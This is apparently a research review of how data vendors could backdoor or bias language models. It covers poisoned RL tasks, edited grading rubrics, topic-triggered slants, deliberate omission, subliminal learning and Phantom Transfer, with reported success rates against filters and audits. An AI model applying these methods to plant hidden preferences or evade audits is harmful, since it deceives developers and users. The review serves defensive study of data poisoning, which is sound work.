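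Guo and colleagues' results bear on Rando and Tramèr's claim about generalisation. On a 3-billion-parameter model, they compared fine-tuning on 200 poisoned demonstrations with reinforcement learning on 200 poisoned tasks. For harmful requests similar to those in training, the demonstrations succeeded more often, at 79% against 69%. For different kinds of harm, such as misuse of software agents and malicious code, the tasks achieved 82% and the demonstrations only 39%, from a starting point of 22%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to generalise, but less widely than reinforcement learning. The comparison involves one small model and an attack designed for reinforcement learning, so the gap may differ in size elsewhere. Poisoning a reward model was the least effective route in the same set of comparisons.

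Every reference answer in the poisoned tasks could be correct, so a client that checked only the solutions would find nothing wrong, though anyone who read the prompts would see a problem. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their triggers are long instructions, which are easier to detect than a short phrase, and that the method currently works only for getting the model to comply with harmful requests. The experiment shows that prompts alone can plant a backdoor in this kind of training, but not that a vendor could get such prompts past a reviewer.

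### Grading criteria

For tasks without a reference answer, developers use the rubrics described earlier. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) denotes the reward by J(x, y, R), the score that a language-model judge gives to the answer y to prompt x under the rubric R. A vendor often writes both the prompt and the rubric.

*RubricArmor* (2026) reports that even without an attacker, missing or vague criteria in rubrics written by language models let poor answers earn high rewards. To fix this before training starts, one process constructs bad answers that score well, and another revises the rubric to catch them. This improved reinforcement learning results in 13 of 15 settings compared with other methods.

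A dishonest vendor could also leave a criterion out of a rubric, which avoids making a false statement. Suppose that rubrics for investment memos normally require a discussion of risks, but the ones attached to prompts with a certain phrase don't. Each rubric might look reasonable, since no list of criteria is complete. As with the letters of praise, the evidence would be the link between the omission and the phrase.

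The closest experiment is in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026), where a fixed judge compares pairs of answers using a written rubric. The attacker edits the rubric so that the judge performs as well as before on a standard benchmark but changes its preferences in a chosen subject area. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, the edits reduced accuracy in that area by up to 27.9%. The bias carried over into models trained on the judge's verdicts, and replacing the rubric afterwards did not remove it. A client that validates rubrics only on a general benchmark would miss such an edit.

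Attackers can also target the judge's training. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of this research, describes an attack that inflated scores by 20% even when the attacker could influence only the judge's training inputs, not the labels. The review recommends treating rubric design as a security matter rather than routine administration.

A search found no experiment that planted a trigger through the rubrics of individual tasks. Guo and colleagues altered tasks but not how the checker graded them. The edited rubrics shifted a judge's preferences across a whole subject, but without any trigger. It is therefore unknown how many incomplete rubrics a vendor would need, or whether the resulting behavior would survive the rest of training.

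## Topics as triggers and topics left out

A trigger phrase has to recur often enough for the model to learn it, and a client that reads enough prompts may notice the repetition. A subject can recur without looking odd, because fifty prompts about one politician can all be worded differently and need to share only a name that people expect to see. The subject itself can then act as the trigger, changing the model's behaviour whenever a user brings it up. A vendor can also do harm without planting anything, by leaving a subject out or supplying far too much of it.

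A topic trigger is less secret than a trigger phrase because anyone who asks about the topic sets it off. A client that tested the topic would see the effect, but it is hard to know which of several thousand topics to test.

### Slanted answers about one subject

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained models to answer as if a hidden instruction followed every question on a chosen subject. The instruction is "virtual" because nobody types it when the model is in use. To make the poisoned examples, the researchers had ChatGPT write varied prompts about the subject and another OpenAI model answer them with an extra instruction to tilt the tone slightly. They then deleted that instruction, leaving ordinary questions paired with slanted answers.

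They put 520 of these examples among the 52,002 demonstrations for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. They trained a separate model for each subject and direction, and had ChatGPT rate the tone of its answers to 200 new prompts. They also tested a defence in which ChatGPT scored every training example for accuracy and they discarded those with low scores. The last column is calculated from the size of each filtered dataset and the share of it that was still poisoned.

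| Subject and planted tone | Answers with that tone, unpoisoned model | Poisoned model | Poisoned examples left by the filter, of 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0% | 44.5% | About 14 |
| OpenAI, negative | 6% | 72% | About 3 |
| Abortion, negative | 10% | 32% | About 64 |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 93% | About 106 |
| OpenAI, positive | 82% | 97% | About 12 |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 73% | About 83 |

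The attack on Biden worked with far fewer examples. With 26 poisoned examples, 26% of answers were negative, and with 52, 40% were. The ordinary Alpaca data contained only seven prompts that mentioned Biden, so even 26 poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones by almost four to one.

The slant was mostly limited to the targeted subject. After the model was trained to be negative about Biden, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, and those about Donald Trump from 35.5% to 36%. Negative training on OpenAI had the largest effect on a related subject, raising negative answers about DeepMind from about 6% to 11.5%. GPT-4's average rating of answers to general prompts hardly changed, so a general test of quality would not have revealed the attack.

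A type of task can also be the trigger. Yan and colleagues used requests for Python code to trigger a harmless extra line, which appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems but only 3% of answers to Java problems.

Larger models were no less likely to give slanted answers. After fine-tuning with a method that needs fewer computing resources, a 7-billion-parameter model gave negative answers about Biden 33% of the time, and a 65-billion-parameter model did so 40.5% of the time. In the code experiment, however, a 13-billion-parameter model produced the planted line less often than the 7-billion-parameter one.

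### What the filter missed

Yan and colleagues describe filtering as an effective defence, and it did remove at least 97% of the poisoned examples meant to produce negative answers about Biden and OpenAI. But it also removed about 82% of the clean examples, and a client that had paid for them would be reluctant to lose them.

The filter did no better than chance against positive answers about Biden. It removed 80% of the poisoned examples and 82% of the clean ones, so the poisoned share of the data rose from 1% to 1.14%. Positive answers about abortion are more worrying because the attack had doubled their frequency. The filter removed 84% of the poisoned examples in that case. The researchers report that filtering still weakened the attack in these cases, probably because fewer poisoned examples remained.

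The filter judged accuracy, and a flattering answer can be accurate. Human reviewers face the same problem. When asked for an overview of Biden's position on gun violence, one model with the negative slant listed his proposals correctly, then added that many critics thought he had done too little. GPT-4 rated this answer 7 out of 10 and the unpoisoned model's answer 8. A careful reviewer could object that the question was about Biden's position rather than his critics, but a reviewer checking facts would probably accept the answer.

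Slanted answers are still easier to detect than the correct-label poisoning of reviews, because a reviewer could object to something in each example. Across all the test prompts about Biden, the average rating fell from 7.3 to 5.3. A client that asked reviewers to check for balance as well as accuracy would have a reasonable chance of catching the negative versions.

Some slants are even harder to object to. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) used creative tasks, such as writing a poem from a title, as the trigger. The poisoned answers mentioned a chosen year, animal, place or person, and a poem that mentions 1997 is still a proper answer to most titles. The researchers mixed ten poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones from twenty other tasks. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, using 16 versions of the attack on each.

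On average, the planted item appeared in 38.8% of new poems. In 11 of the 12 models, the best version of the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. The item appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to other tasks, and scores on three standard tests moved by about one percentage point. The best version differed between items, so a single test of a model's vulnerability would be misleading.

Sun and colleagues call the poisoned examples indistinguishable from ordinary ones, but half of the versions put the planted word in capitals, and half used it five times in each answer. Ten poems that all repeat GUATEMALA would attract attention. The attack's success rate fell from 34% for 100-word answers to 12% for 1,000-word answers, so a vendor's long memos may carry a slant less reliably than short answers.

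The clean data in this experiment contained no examples of writing a poem from a title, so the attacker supplied every example of that task. A vendor would be in the same position only if the client had no other source of examples on the subject.

### Accurate answers to one-sided questions

A vendor that controls the prompts could bias a model without writing any slanted answers. For example, to make a model's output about one maker of medical pumps more negative, it could write prompts about that company's recalls and lawsuits, and about its competitors' new products. Every answer would be accurate, complete and fair to its question. The reviewer who objected to the answer on gun violence would find nothing wrong with these answers, because the slant is entirely in the vendor's choice of questions.

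Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that if two views of an issue are equally common in reality but such a selection leaves mostly one of them in the training data, the model may learn that this view is the normal one. Their motivating example is a company that trains a model on real news articles and unintentionally picks too many from one side.

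Their experiment, however, used openly hostile answers. They had Claude 3 answer questions about Biden in the manner of a Fox News personality, then mixed as many as 100 of these answers into 5,000 training examples. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all learned a significant political bias, while OpenAI's moderation system blocked the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. Among 24 open models, the larger ones were generally more susceptible. These results strengthen the case that slanted answers work, but they provide little evidence about whether a one-sided choice of accurate answers would work too.

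One-sided selection would probably often have a weak effect, because a model learns little from an answer it already predicts. When a prompt asks for the main criticisms of a company, the model already predicts an unfavourable answer. A vendor would therefore do better with neutral questions whose true answers happen to be unfavourable, such as how the company's latest pump performed. No experiment found for this review tests that prediction.

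As a control, Yan and colleagues added the same prompts about each subject but paired them with honest answers. The share of negative answers rose from 0% to 0.5% for Biden, and fell from 6% to 4% for OpenAI and from 10% to 8.5% for abortion. Adding hundreds of prompts about a subject therefore had little effect on tone. But these prompts were varied, and the result might be different if the questions had all been slanted the same way.

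### What happens when a topic disappears

The effect of leaving a subject out is easiest to see if the training loss is divided by topic:

L = Σ wₖ · Lₖ

Here wₖ is the share of prompts about topic k, and Lₖ is the average loss on those prompts. The vendor's choice of prompts sets the weights. Suppose a client orders 10,000 demonstrations and expects 2% of them, or 200, to cover children's medicine. The vendor delivers 20 and fills the other 180 places with other subjects. The weight of children's medicine falls from 0.02 to 0.002, so errors on that subject contribute a tenth as much to the training loss.

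Cutting a topic barely changes the usual quality figures. Overall label accuracy is Σ wₖ · aₖ, where wₖ is topic k's share of the labels and aₖ is the accuracy on that topic. If 95% of the labels are right on every topic, overall accuracy stays at 95% after the cut. The same is true of agreement between annotators. If children's medicine is hard and only 85% of its labels are right, cutting it raises overall accuracy from 94.8% to almost 95%, so a vendor that drops a difficult subject may look slightly more reliable.

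A tenfold cut in weight does not make the model ten times worse. How much it matters depends on whether the model can tell the topic from the rest. Imagine one adjustable tendency θ, such as how cautious an answer should be, where the right value is 1 on the topic and 0 everywhere else. If the model has to use a single value for everything, training minimises

w · (θ − 1)² + (1 − w) · θ²

and the best value is θ = w. The topic has almost no influence at 2% and even less at 0.2%. But a model that recognises the topic can learn a separate value for it, and then the important question is whether it has seen enough examples. Large language models are good at recognising topics, so the fall from 200 examples to 20 probably matters more than the fall in percentage.

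### How many examples are enough

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured this for harmful requests. They trained LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 general instructions, then added between 100 and 2,000 demonstrations in which the model answered a harmful request safely, usually by refusing. They reported detailed results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and found similar patterns in the other models.

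With no added safety data, 44 of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, where 500 is about 2.4% of the training data. A vendor that cut the safety examples to 50 would be using fewer than the smallest nonzero number the researchers tested, so the effect of that cut is unmeasured.

Standard tests would not have revealed the gap. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the model scored 77.2% without any safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

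Too many examples caused the opposite problem. With 2,000, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as questions about killing weeds or where to shoot a photo. Nobody had falsified an answer, and nearly every refusal in the training data was correct. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the data contained too few harmless prompts with alarming wording. If so, the model learned to associate certain words with refusals because it saw few counterexamples.

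This experiment is the best evidence that a vendor could damage a model through the mixture of prompts alone. The vendor wouldn't need to increase the total amount of safety data much. If it wrote many dangerous requests about one subject and left out the innocent questions people ask about it, the model might become unhelpful on that subject even though reviewers approved each refusal in the data. The experiment makes this plausible, but it produced over-refusal across many subjects and did not test whether it could be confined to one.

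### How topics vary without an attacker

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) show in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* how much the choice of topics depends on who writes the prompts and what they have been asked to do. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. Participants chose their own subjects, but some conversations had to be about something that reflected their values and others about something controversial. In the rest, they could ask anything.

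A clustering program put 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics. The instructions strongly affected which topics people chose. Those asked to be controversial wrote more about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict, while those free to ask anything wrote more about recipes, travel and popular culture. Climate change was the only topic that did not vary significantly with the type of conversation.

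The writers' backgrounds mattered less. After controlling for the instructions, the researchers found that 11% of the tested links between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older people wrote more about elections and travel than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. But most groups of very similar prompts came from a broad mix of writers. A diverse workforce therefore does not guarantee diverse topics or varied wording if everyone follows the same instructions.

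The mix of topics can also change which answers seem best. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked highly in controversial conversations but not in unrestricted ones, while the reverse was true of Claude 2. Kirk and colleagues only compared models and did not train them, but a reward model trained mostly on controversial prompts would get different evidence of what people like.

A shortage of prompts about one subject, like a repeated phrase, may be deliberate or accidental. Comparing topic counts across vendors could reveal the shortage but not whether it was deliberate.

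### Deliberate omission

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes almost exactly this threat. In its example, a malicious participant in a joint project to improve a legal model withholds every document about a particular statute. The model would then make more errors on that area of law, or more often answer that it didn't know. The paper reports no experiment testing this example.

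The only experiment found on deliberate omission used small classifiers. In *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*, Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021) tried to make a model misclassify one chosen test item only by removing correctly labelled training examples. In the simplest version, they picked a wrong class for the item and removed the examples from other classes that were most similar to it. Most of the similar examples that remained then belonged to the wrong class.

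In one test, the researchers removed 20 of 400 images of handwritten digits. They succeeded every time when they knew exactly how a small neural network would be trained, and the simplest version succeeded 45% of the time without that knowledge. With film reviews and full knowledge of the model, the success rate was 80%. On photographs in ten classes, they attacked three larger networks without knowing which ones and succeeded between 14% and 25% of the time. Overall accuracy hardly changed in any experiment.

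The result shows that omission alone can be an attack, even when every remaining label is correct. But the experiment differs greatly from an attack on a chatbot. The attackers could see the whole dataset and choose what to delete, whereas a vendor sees only its own part. They also targeted a single item, while a vendor would want to weaken the model on a whole subject. Barash and colleagues note that a client who knew how large the dataset should be might detect the omission, but a vendor could still deliver the full number of prompts by writing more about something else.

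A brief search found no experiment in which researchers deliberately left a topic out of a language model's training data. This half of the threat is therefore inferred from small classifiers and from unintended gaps.

### How far other data fill the gap

Buying from many sources can limit the damage a vendor does by leaving out a topic. If a vendor supplies 30% of the prompts on a topic and omits them all, the client might have 140 examples instead of 200, which is unlikely to matter. The damage depends on the vendor's share of the prompts on that topic, and its share of the whole dataset is almost irrelevant. A small vendor that supplies 90% of the prompts about children's medicine can do more damage to that subject than a large one that supplies 10%.

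Other sources also weaken a slant. Yan and colleagues kept about 260 poisoned examples in the training data, or 0.5%, and varied the number of honest examples on the same subject:

| Honest examples on the subject, share of data | Negative answers about Biden | Planted line in Python code |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.5% | 29.3% |
| 0.25% | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| 0.5% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.75% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
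| 1.0% | 13.0% | 1.2% |

(For Biden, the first row includes the seven prompts already in the Alpaca data.) Twice as many honest examples as poisoned ones nearly eliminated the planted code and cut the negative answers by more than two thirds. Souly and colleagues found that large amounts of clean data did little against a trigger phrase, but here the trigger was the subject itself, so the clean data in the table contained it. Honest prompts about an unrelated subject, such as cooking, would not have had this effect. The researchers point out that a developer can easily cover the popular programming languages but not every controversial subject.

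So the objection is weaker for the specialised subjects that clients hire vendors to cover than for common ones. It may also be weaker for languages with little written material. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests that attackers could more easily saturate the internet text available in such a language. The paper is about pretraining, but a developer that commissions prompts in the same language probably has few other vendors to choose from.

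Models also generalise, so they may respond safely on a topic that was left out of their examples. The safety examples in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment came from one collection of harmful questions, yet they reduced harm on separate tests of hate speech, controversial claims and physical safety. A vendor that omitted one of those subjects might therefore have had little effect on the model's behaviour.

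In the same experiment, the protection weakened when the grammatical form of the requests changed. A model trained on harmful requests phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than one trained on the same requests phrased as instructions. Training can also change a model's answers on one subject while barely affecting related subjects, at least when the data contain ordinary answers about the related subjects. For example, some models slant their answers about OpenAI but leave their answers about Google almost unchanged.

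A model can learn to refuse dangerous requests from prompts on many subjects, so one vendor's omission of a subject would probably have little effect on refusals. The right dose for a small child is much harder to learn from prompts about other subjects. Researchers could measure how much harder by training two copies of a model on the same total number of correct demonstrations, but giving one copy only a tenth as many on one specialised subject.

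## When a model drafts the answers or multiplies the prompts

Clients pay vendors for human work, but a language model may write some of the data. A contractor may have a chatbot draft the answers, or the client may buy a few hundred human-written prompts and have a model turn them into thousands. Either way, the model determines many small details that a person would otherwise have chosen, and anyone who can influence the model can influence those details.

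### How often workers use a model

The measured rates of language model use come from crowdworkers on research platforms, not from vendors' staff. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarising task. They based the estimate on keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text, and warned that other tasks might suit language models less well.

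More recent rates vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people in the United States to answer a survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who both copied long passages of the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted to using a model. With the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

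Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used a model. When they asked a group on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting instead, but they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model. Another measure of quality was also poor, as 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

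*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers said they had seen machine-written responses. About six of those 44 kept the responses in their data without treating them differently.

These rates are a poor guide to vendors, because their pay, monitoring and tasks are so different. But a dishonest vendor could exploit the habit by giving its staff a drafting tool with a hidden system prompt (instructions the model receives before each request). The staff could then plant a preference without knowing it.

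### Preferences that pass through unrelated text

In the hidden-instruction experiment by Yan and colleagues, the slanted answers were about the targeted subject. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through text that never mentions the subject, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls, and the model then continues short lists of numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the system prompt. When the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

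Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the shared starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it, and a simplified version is easy to derive. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount δ. For a given input, their outputs then differ by about Jδ, where J records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student's parameters by η·JᵀJδ, where η is the step size. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by δ:

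δ · ( η JᵀJδ ) = η · |Jδ|²

A square cannot be negative, so a student that imitates the teacher on any input, even lists of numbers, never moves away from the teacher and usually moves a little closer. If the student started from different parameters, its J would be different and the product could have either sign. The derivation is only a rough guide to the owl experiment, because it assumes that training changed the teacher's parameters, and the owl teacher only received an instruction.

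The early results fitted this explanation, since a Qwen student model learned almost nothing from data written by GPT-4o. A contractor's chatbot would then pose little danger to a client unless it shared a base model with the model being trained.

Tang and colleagues have since shown that a shared base model helps a great deal but is not necessary. They worked mostly with Pythia models of 160 million parameters. When the teacher and student began as the same model, 97% of students gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any student in the control group did. Among those, the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their pretraining data, 19% of students did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

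They also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, matching only how often each number had appeared at the start of the teacher's answers. The random numbers produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in a second model family. Part of the preference was therefore transmitted through the frequencies. As with the product reviews, a reader could not see it in any single example.

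Feng and colleagues describe a related method, logit-linear selection, that needs no new text. It takes an existing set of preference pairs and keeps those that better fit how a model given the hidden instruction would respond. Training on the selected pairs passes on the instructed preference, although nobody has edited an answer or falsified a preference label. This resembles Gardner and colleagues' imaginary writer, who biases a dataset only by deciding what to discard.

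### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning from lists of numbers to answers to ordinary questions, which are what vendors sell. Their attack worked between unrelated models. They started with the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca and used either Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the teacher. In the system prompt, they instructed the teacher to love Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom and to let this show in its answers. A second instruction was to answer as briefly as possible.

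The researchers then removed every example that matched any of about 100 telltale patterns for the target. They also had GPT-5.1-mini rate each remaining example three times for any sign of the preference, and discarded it if any rating was above zero. The remaining data looked like examples for teaching a model to be concise. The British set, for example, describes an API as "a software intermediary".

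They fine-tuned four main students on the results and asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, leader or country. With Gemma-3 as the teacher, the students named the target this often:

| Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3-12B | OLMo-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
| Reagan | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
| Stalin | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |
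| United Kingdom | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |

When the same teacher wrote concise answers without the preference, students trained on them named the target at most 2% of the time. Of three other students, the one from the Llama family named Reagan in 74% of answers and Catholicism in 40%, the Qwen student in 96% and 12%, and the newer Gemma student in 6% and 38%.

When GPT-4.1 was the teacher, sharing its base model still seemed to help the student. A GPT-4.1 student named Catholicism, Reagan and the United Kingdom at least 90% of the time, compared with 10% to 34% for a Gemma-3 student. The teacher's data about Stalin had almost no effect on any student, perhaps because GPT-4.1 refused to play an admirer of Stalin.

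An attacker could not count on the attack working for a particular target. Draganov and colleagues also tried 30 public figures, with 10,000 examples for each. In the largest student, with 27 billion parameters, mentions rose by more than 40 points for five people, including Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela, but by no more than 10 points for 20 of them. The attack tended to work better for people the model already favored, although this pattern was weaker in the largest student. A vendor that wanted to promote an obscure supplier might see no effect.

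Results in the paper's appendix suggest that a drop in benchmark scores could also be a warning sign. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma-3's clean answers but 23% to 36% after training on its poisoned ones. A client that compared those scores would have reason to investigate. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the drop was much smaller, from 70% to between 56% and 63%.

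### Why filtering failed

Draganov and colleagues tested ten defences that work on the dataset, plus a control that removed a random tenth of the examples. They tested the first six conditions below on every combination of four students and four targets, with Gemma-3 as the teacher. The figures are averages over those sixteen combinations, and the bottom row is the average of the individual results without any defence.

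| What the defender did | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|
| Removed a random tenth | 56% |
| Removed examples with unusually frequent words | 52% |
| The same, using a clean copy of the dataset for comparison | 53% |
| Removed examples a language model found suspicious | 53% |
| The same, after describing the whole attack to the model | 48% |
| Had another model reword every answer | 36% |
| Nothing | 51% |

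Removing examples at random gave a higher figure than doing nothing, so differences of about five points probably mean very little. Rewording is the only defence in the table with a clear effect. Its reduction of about a third seems worth having, though Draganov and colleagues call the effect marginal. The rate after rewording, 36%, is still far above the rate in clean models.

The filters removed every poisoned example from a dataset with a conventional trigger word, and a fully informed language model removed every example from two reconstructed attacks that encoded information in harmless-looking answers. But none of the filters in the table flagged more than 6% of the Phantom Transfer examples, which is about the same rate as for clean data.

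The researchers tried the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four of them turn each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for clusters or outliers. With these defences, the student still named the target in 30% to 82% of answers. The fifth is a classifier trained on clean data and on real poisoned examples for all four targets, which no client would have. The classifier stopped the attack for Stalin, but the student still named the other targets in 34% to 56% of answers.

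Some examples that passed the first round of filtering show why this is hard. A pro-British teacher model, asked for fruits rich in vitamin C, chose oranges, strawberries and blackcurrants. A pro-Catholic one, asked to complete a rhyme with "fire" and "spire", wrote "choir". A pro-Stalin one made up the password "Vostok77". All of these are good answers. The fully informed filter caught them, but only by treating ordinary words such as "blackcurrants" as suspect, and most of the poisoned examples were less suggestive than these.

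Detecting that a delivery is poisoned may be much easier than cleaning it. Suppose a test flags 20% of clean answers and 22% of poisoned ones, a difference too small to show which answers to delete. In a delivery of 10,000 answers, the test would flag about 2,000 if all were clean and 2,200 if all were poisoned, and chance alone rarely moves the total by more than 80. The client would need to know what to test for and have clean answers to similar prompts to establish the 20% rate.

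Feng and colleagues report that later work found subtle traces of the preference in Phantom Transfer data, and that human readers and language models could often identify them. Some researchers think these traces explain how the preference passes between unrelated models. That would make the attack less mysterious than the original owl experiment. It would also make it somewhat easier to detect than Draganov and colleagues suggest, though they did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

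### The prompts decide how much room there is

The most relevant result for a vendor that writes prompts is that the student picked up more of the bias when the teacher had answered the most open-ended questions. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini score every Alpaca prompt by how many different answers would be acceptable, then trained Gemma-3 on sets of 5,000 pro-Catholic examples. After training on the most open-ended prompts, the student named Catholicism in more than half of its answers, compared with less than 20% after training on prompts from the middle of the range.

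The likely reason is that a closed question has one right answer, which the teacher gives whether or not it loves Catholicism. A request for a metaphor or a story has many possible answers, so the teacher's preference can affect which one it gives. Still, adding poisoned answers to closed questions strengthened the attack more than adding clean examples did.

A vendor could therefore make a backdoor more effective by writing more open-ended prompts. Clients would have no reason to object, because they often want such prompts. But the poisoned answers in this experiment were extremely short, and nobody knows whether the effect would be stronger or weaker in answers as long as a four-page memo.

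### The share of poisoned answers

Except where noted in the paper, the datasets were entirely poisoned, which is the main limitation for this threat. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for trigger phrases, where the number of poisoned examples largely determined success.

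The difference makes sense if the student learns a general bias, which clean answers to ordinary questions can counteract, rather than a response to a rare trigger. If so, a client can protect itself by diluting the vendor's demonstrations with other data, provided it has other data it can trust. A vendor that supplied 5% of the demonstrations would probably have little effect, while one that supplied nearly all of them would be in the same position as the teacher in the experiment.

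The training method may also have made the attack look stronger. Draganov and colleagues trained their open models with low-rank adapters, small additions that developers can train instead of changing the whole model. Feng and colleagues found that every size of adapter they tried transferred Phantom Transfer preferences more strongly than training the whole model did. With the lists of numbers, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained one. A developer that trains all of a model's parameters on its demonstrations might therefore see a weaker effect. However, Feng and colleagues also found that training on more unique examples strengthened the transfer of preferences through lists of numbers.

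None of these experiments tested whether the preference survives later preference training or reinforcement learning. A favourite religion is easy to measure, but planting one is a weak attack. However, Draganov and colleagues got a Llama model to claim superior intelligence in 100% of its answers to yes-or-no questions, compared with 10% after clean training, so the method can spread more than favourites.

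### A hidden trigger and the audits

In another experiment, Draganov and colleagues put a trigger in the prompts. Gemma-3 reworded the Alpaca prompts under an instruction to love Reagan, then answered them under an instruction to love Catholicism. After filtering out references to both, the researchers mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. The student models named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when the question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics or jazz. Mentioning the United States had a smaller effect than mentioning Reagan. Using Catholicism as the trigger for Reagan worked much less well.

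This is probably the closest published experiment to a vendor's use of a model to draft both prompts and answers. A name triggered the backdoor when the model was used, but the filters had removed that name from the training prompts, so a search for a repeated phrase would not have found it. However, half of the data was poisoned, far more than most vendors could arrange.

The researchers also tested whether a client could find the problem by auditing the finished model with Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another and a third judges the conversation. On Petri's default questions, models with a plain preference for Reagan scored between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for "needs attention". An unpoisoned Gemma-3 scored 6.4, so the scores hardly distinguished the poisoned models from a clean one.

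Asking the models directly about their favourite thing or their loyalties worked better. A GPT-5 judge flagged a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned models, against 30% for the control. It was much worse at identifying the problem, mentioning Reagan in at most 40% of its explanations for any model. The control was always Gemma-3, so for the GPT and OLMo students the comparison partly reflects differences between the models. Starting the model's answer for it, with words such as "my loyalty is to", gave mixed results and was possible only with the open models.

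The hidden trigger made auditing harder. With direct questioning, the judge found something wrong with the backdoored Gemma-3 in 80% of evaluations, but with the other three students in only 0% to 20%. The rate for the control was 10%. The judge never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. A client using these audits might learn that a model was odd, but would have little idea what to investigate next.

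### Prompts as seeds

Clients can also introduce a model after delivery. Human prompts are expensive, so a client may treat the vendor's prompts as seeds and have a language model write many variations on each. Suppose there are S seeds, k of them contain a planted pattern, the model writes m variations on each, and the pattern survives in a fraction c of them. Then

poisoned examples = k · m · c

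poisoned share = c · k / S

If a client has 500 seeds, five of them planted, and a model writes 40 variations of each, the client ends up with 20,000 examples. At a survival rate of 60%, 120 of them are poisoned. The count has grown from five to 120, but the share has fallen from 1% to 0.6%. Multiplying the prompts therefore helps an attack that depends on the count, such as a trigger phrase paired with wrong answers, but not one that depends on the share, such as Phantom Transfer.

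That changes if the client multiplies some seeds more than others. For instance, it might ask for extra variations on the prompts its current model fails on. A vendor that knew this could put its pattern in the hardest prompts, which would raise both the number and the share of examples containing the pattern.

The survival rate depends on the kind of pattern. A model that rewords a prompt would probably often drop an odd phrase but keep the subject, the format and the type of request, because those define the task. So seeds seem better for spreading a topic or a sentence type than an exact phrase. The variations would also look more diverse than copies, so someone reading the expanded set might not realise that 120 examples came from five prompts. Reading all 500 seeds before expanding them would be far less work than reading 20,000 examples afterwards.

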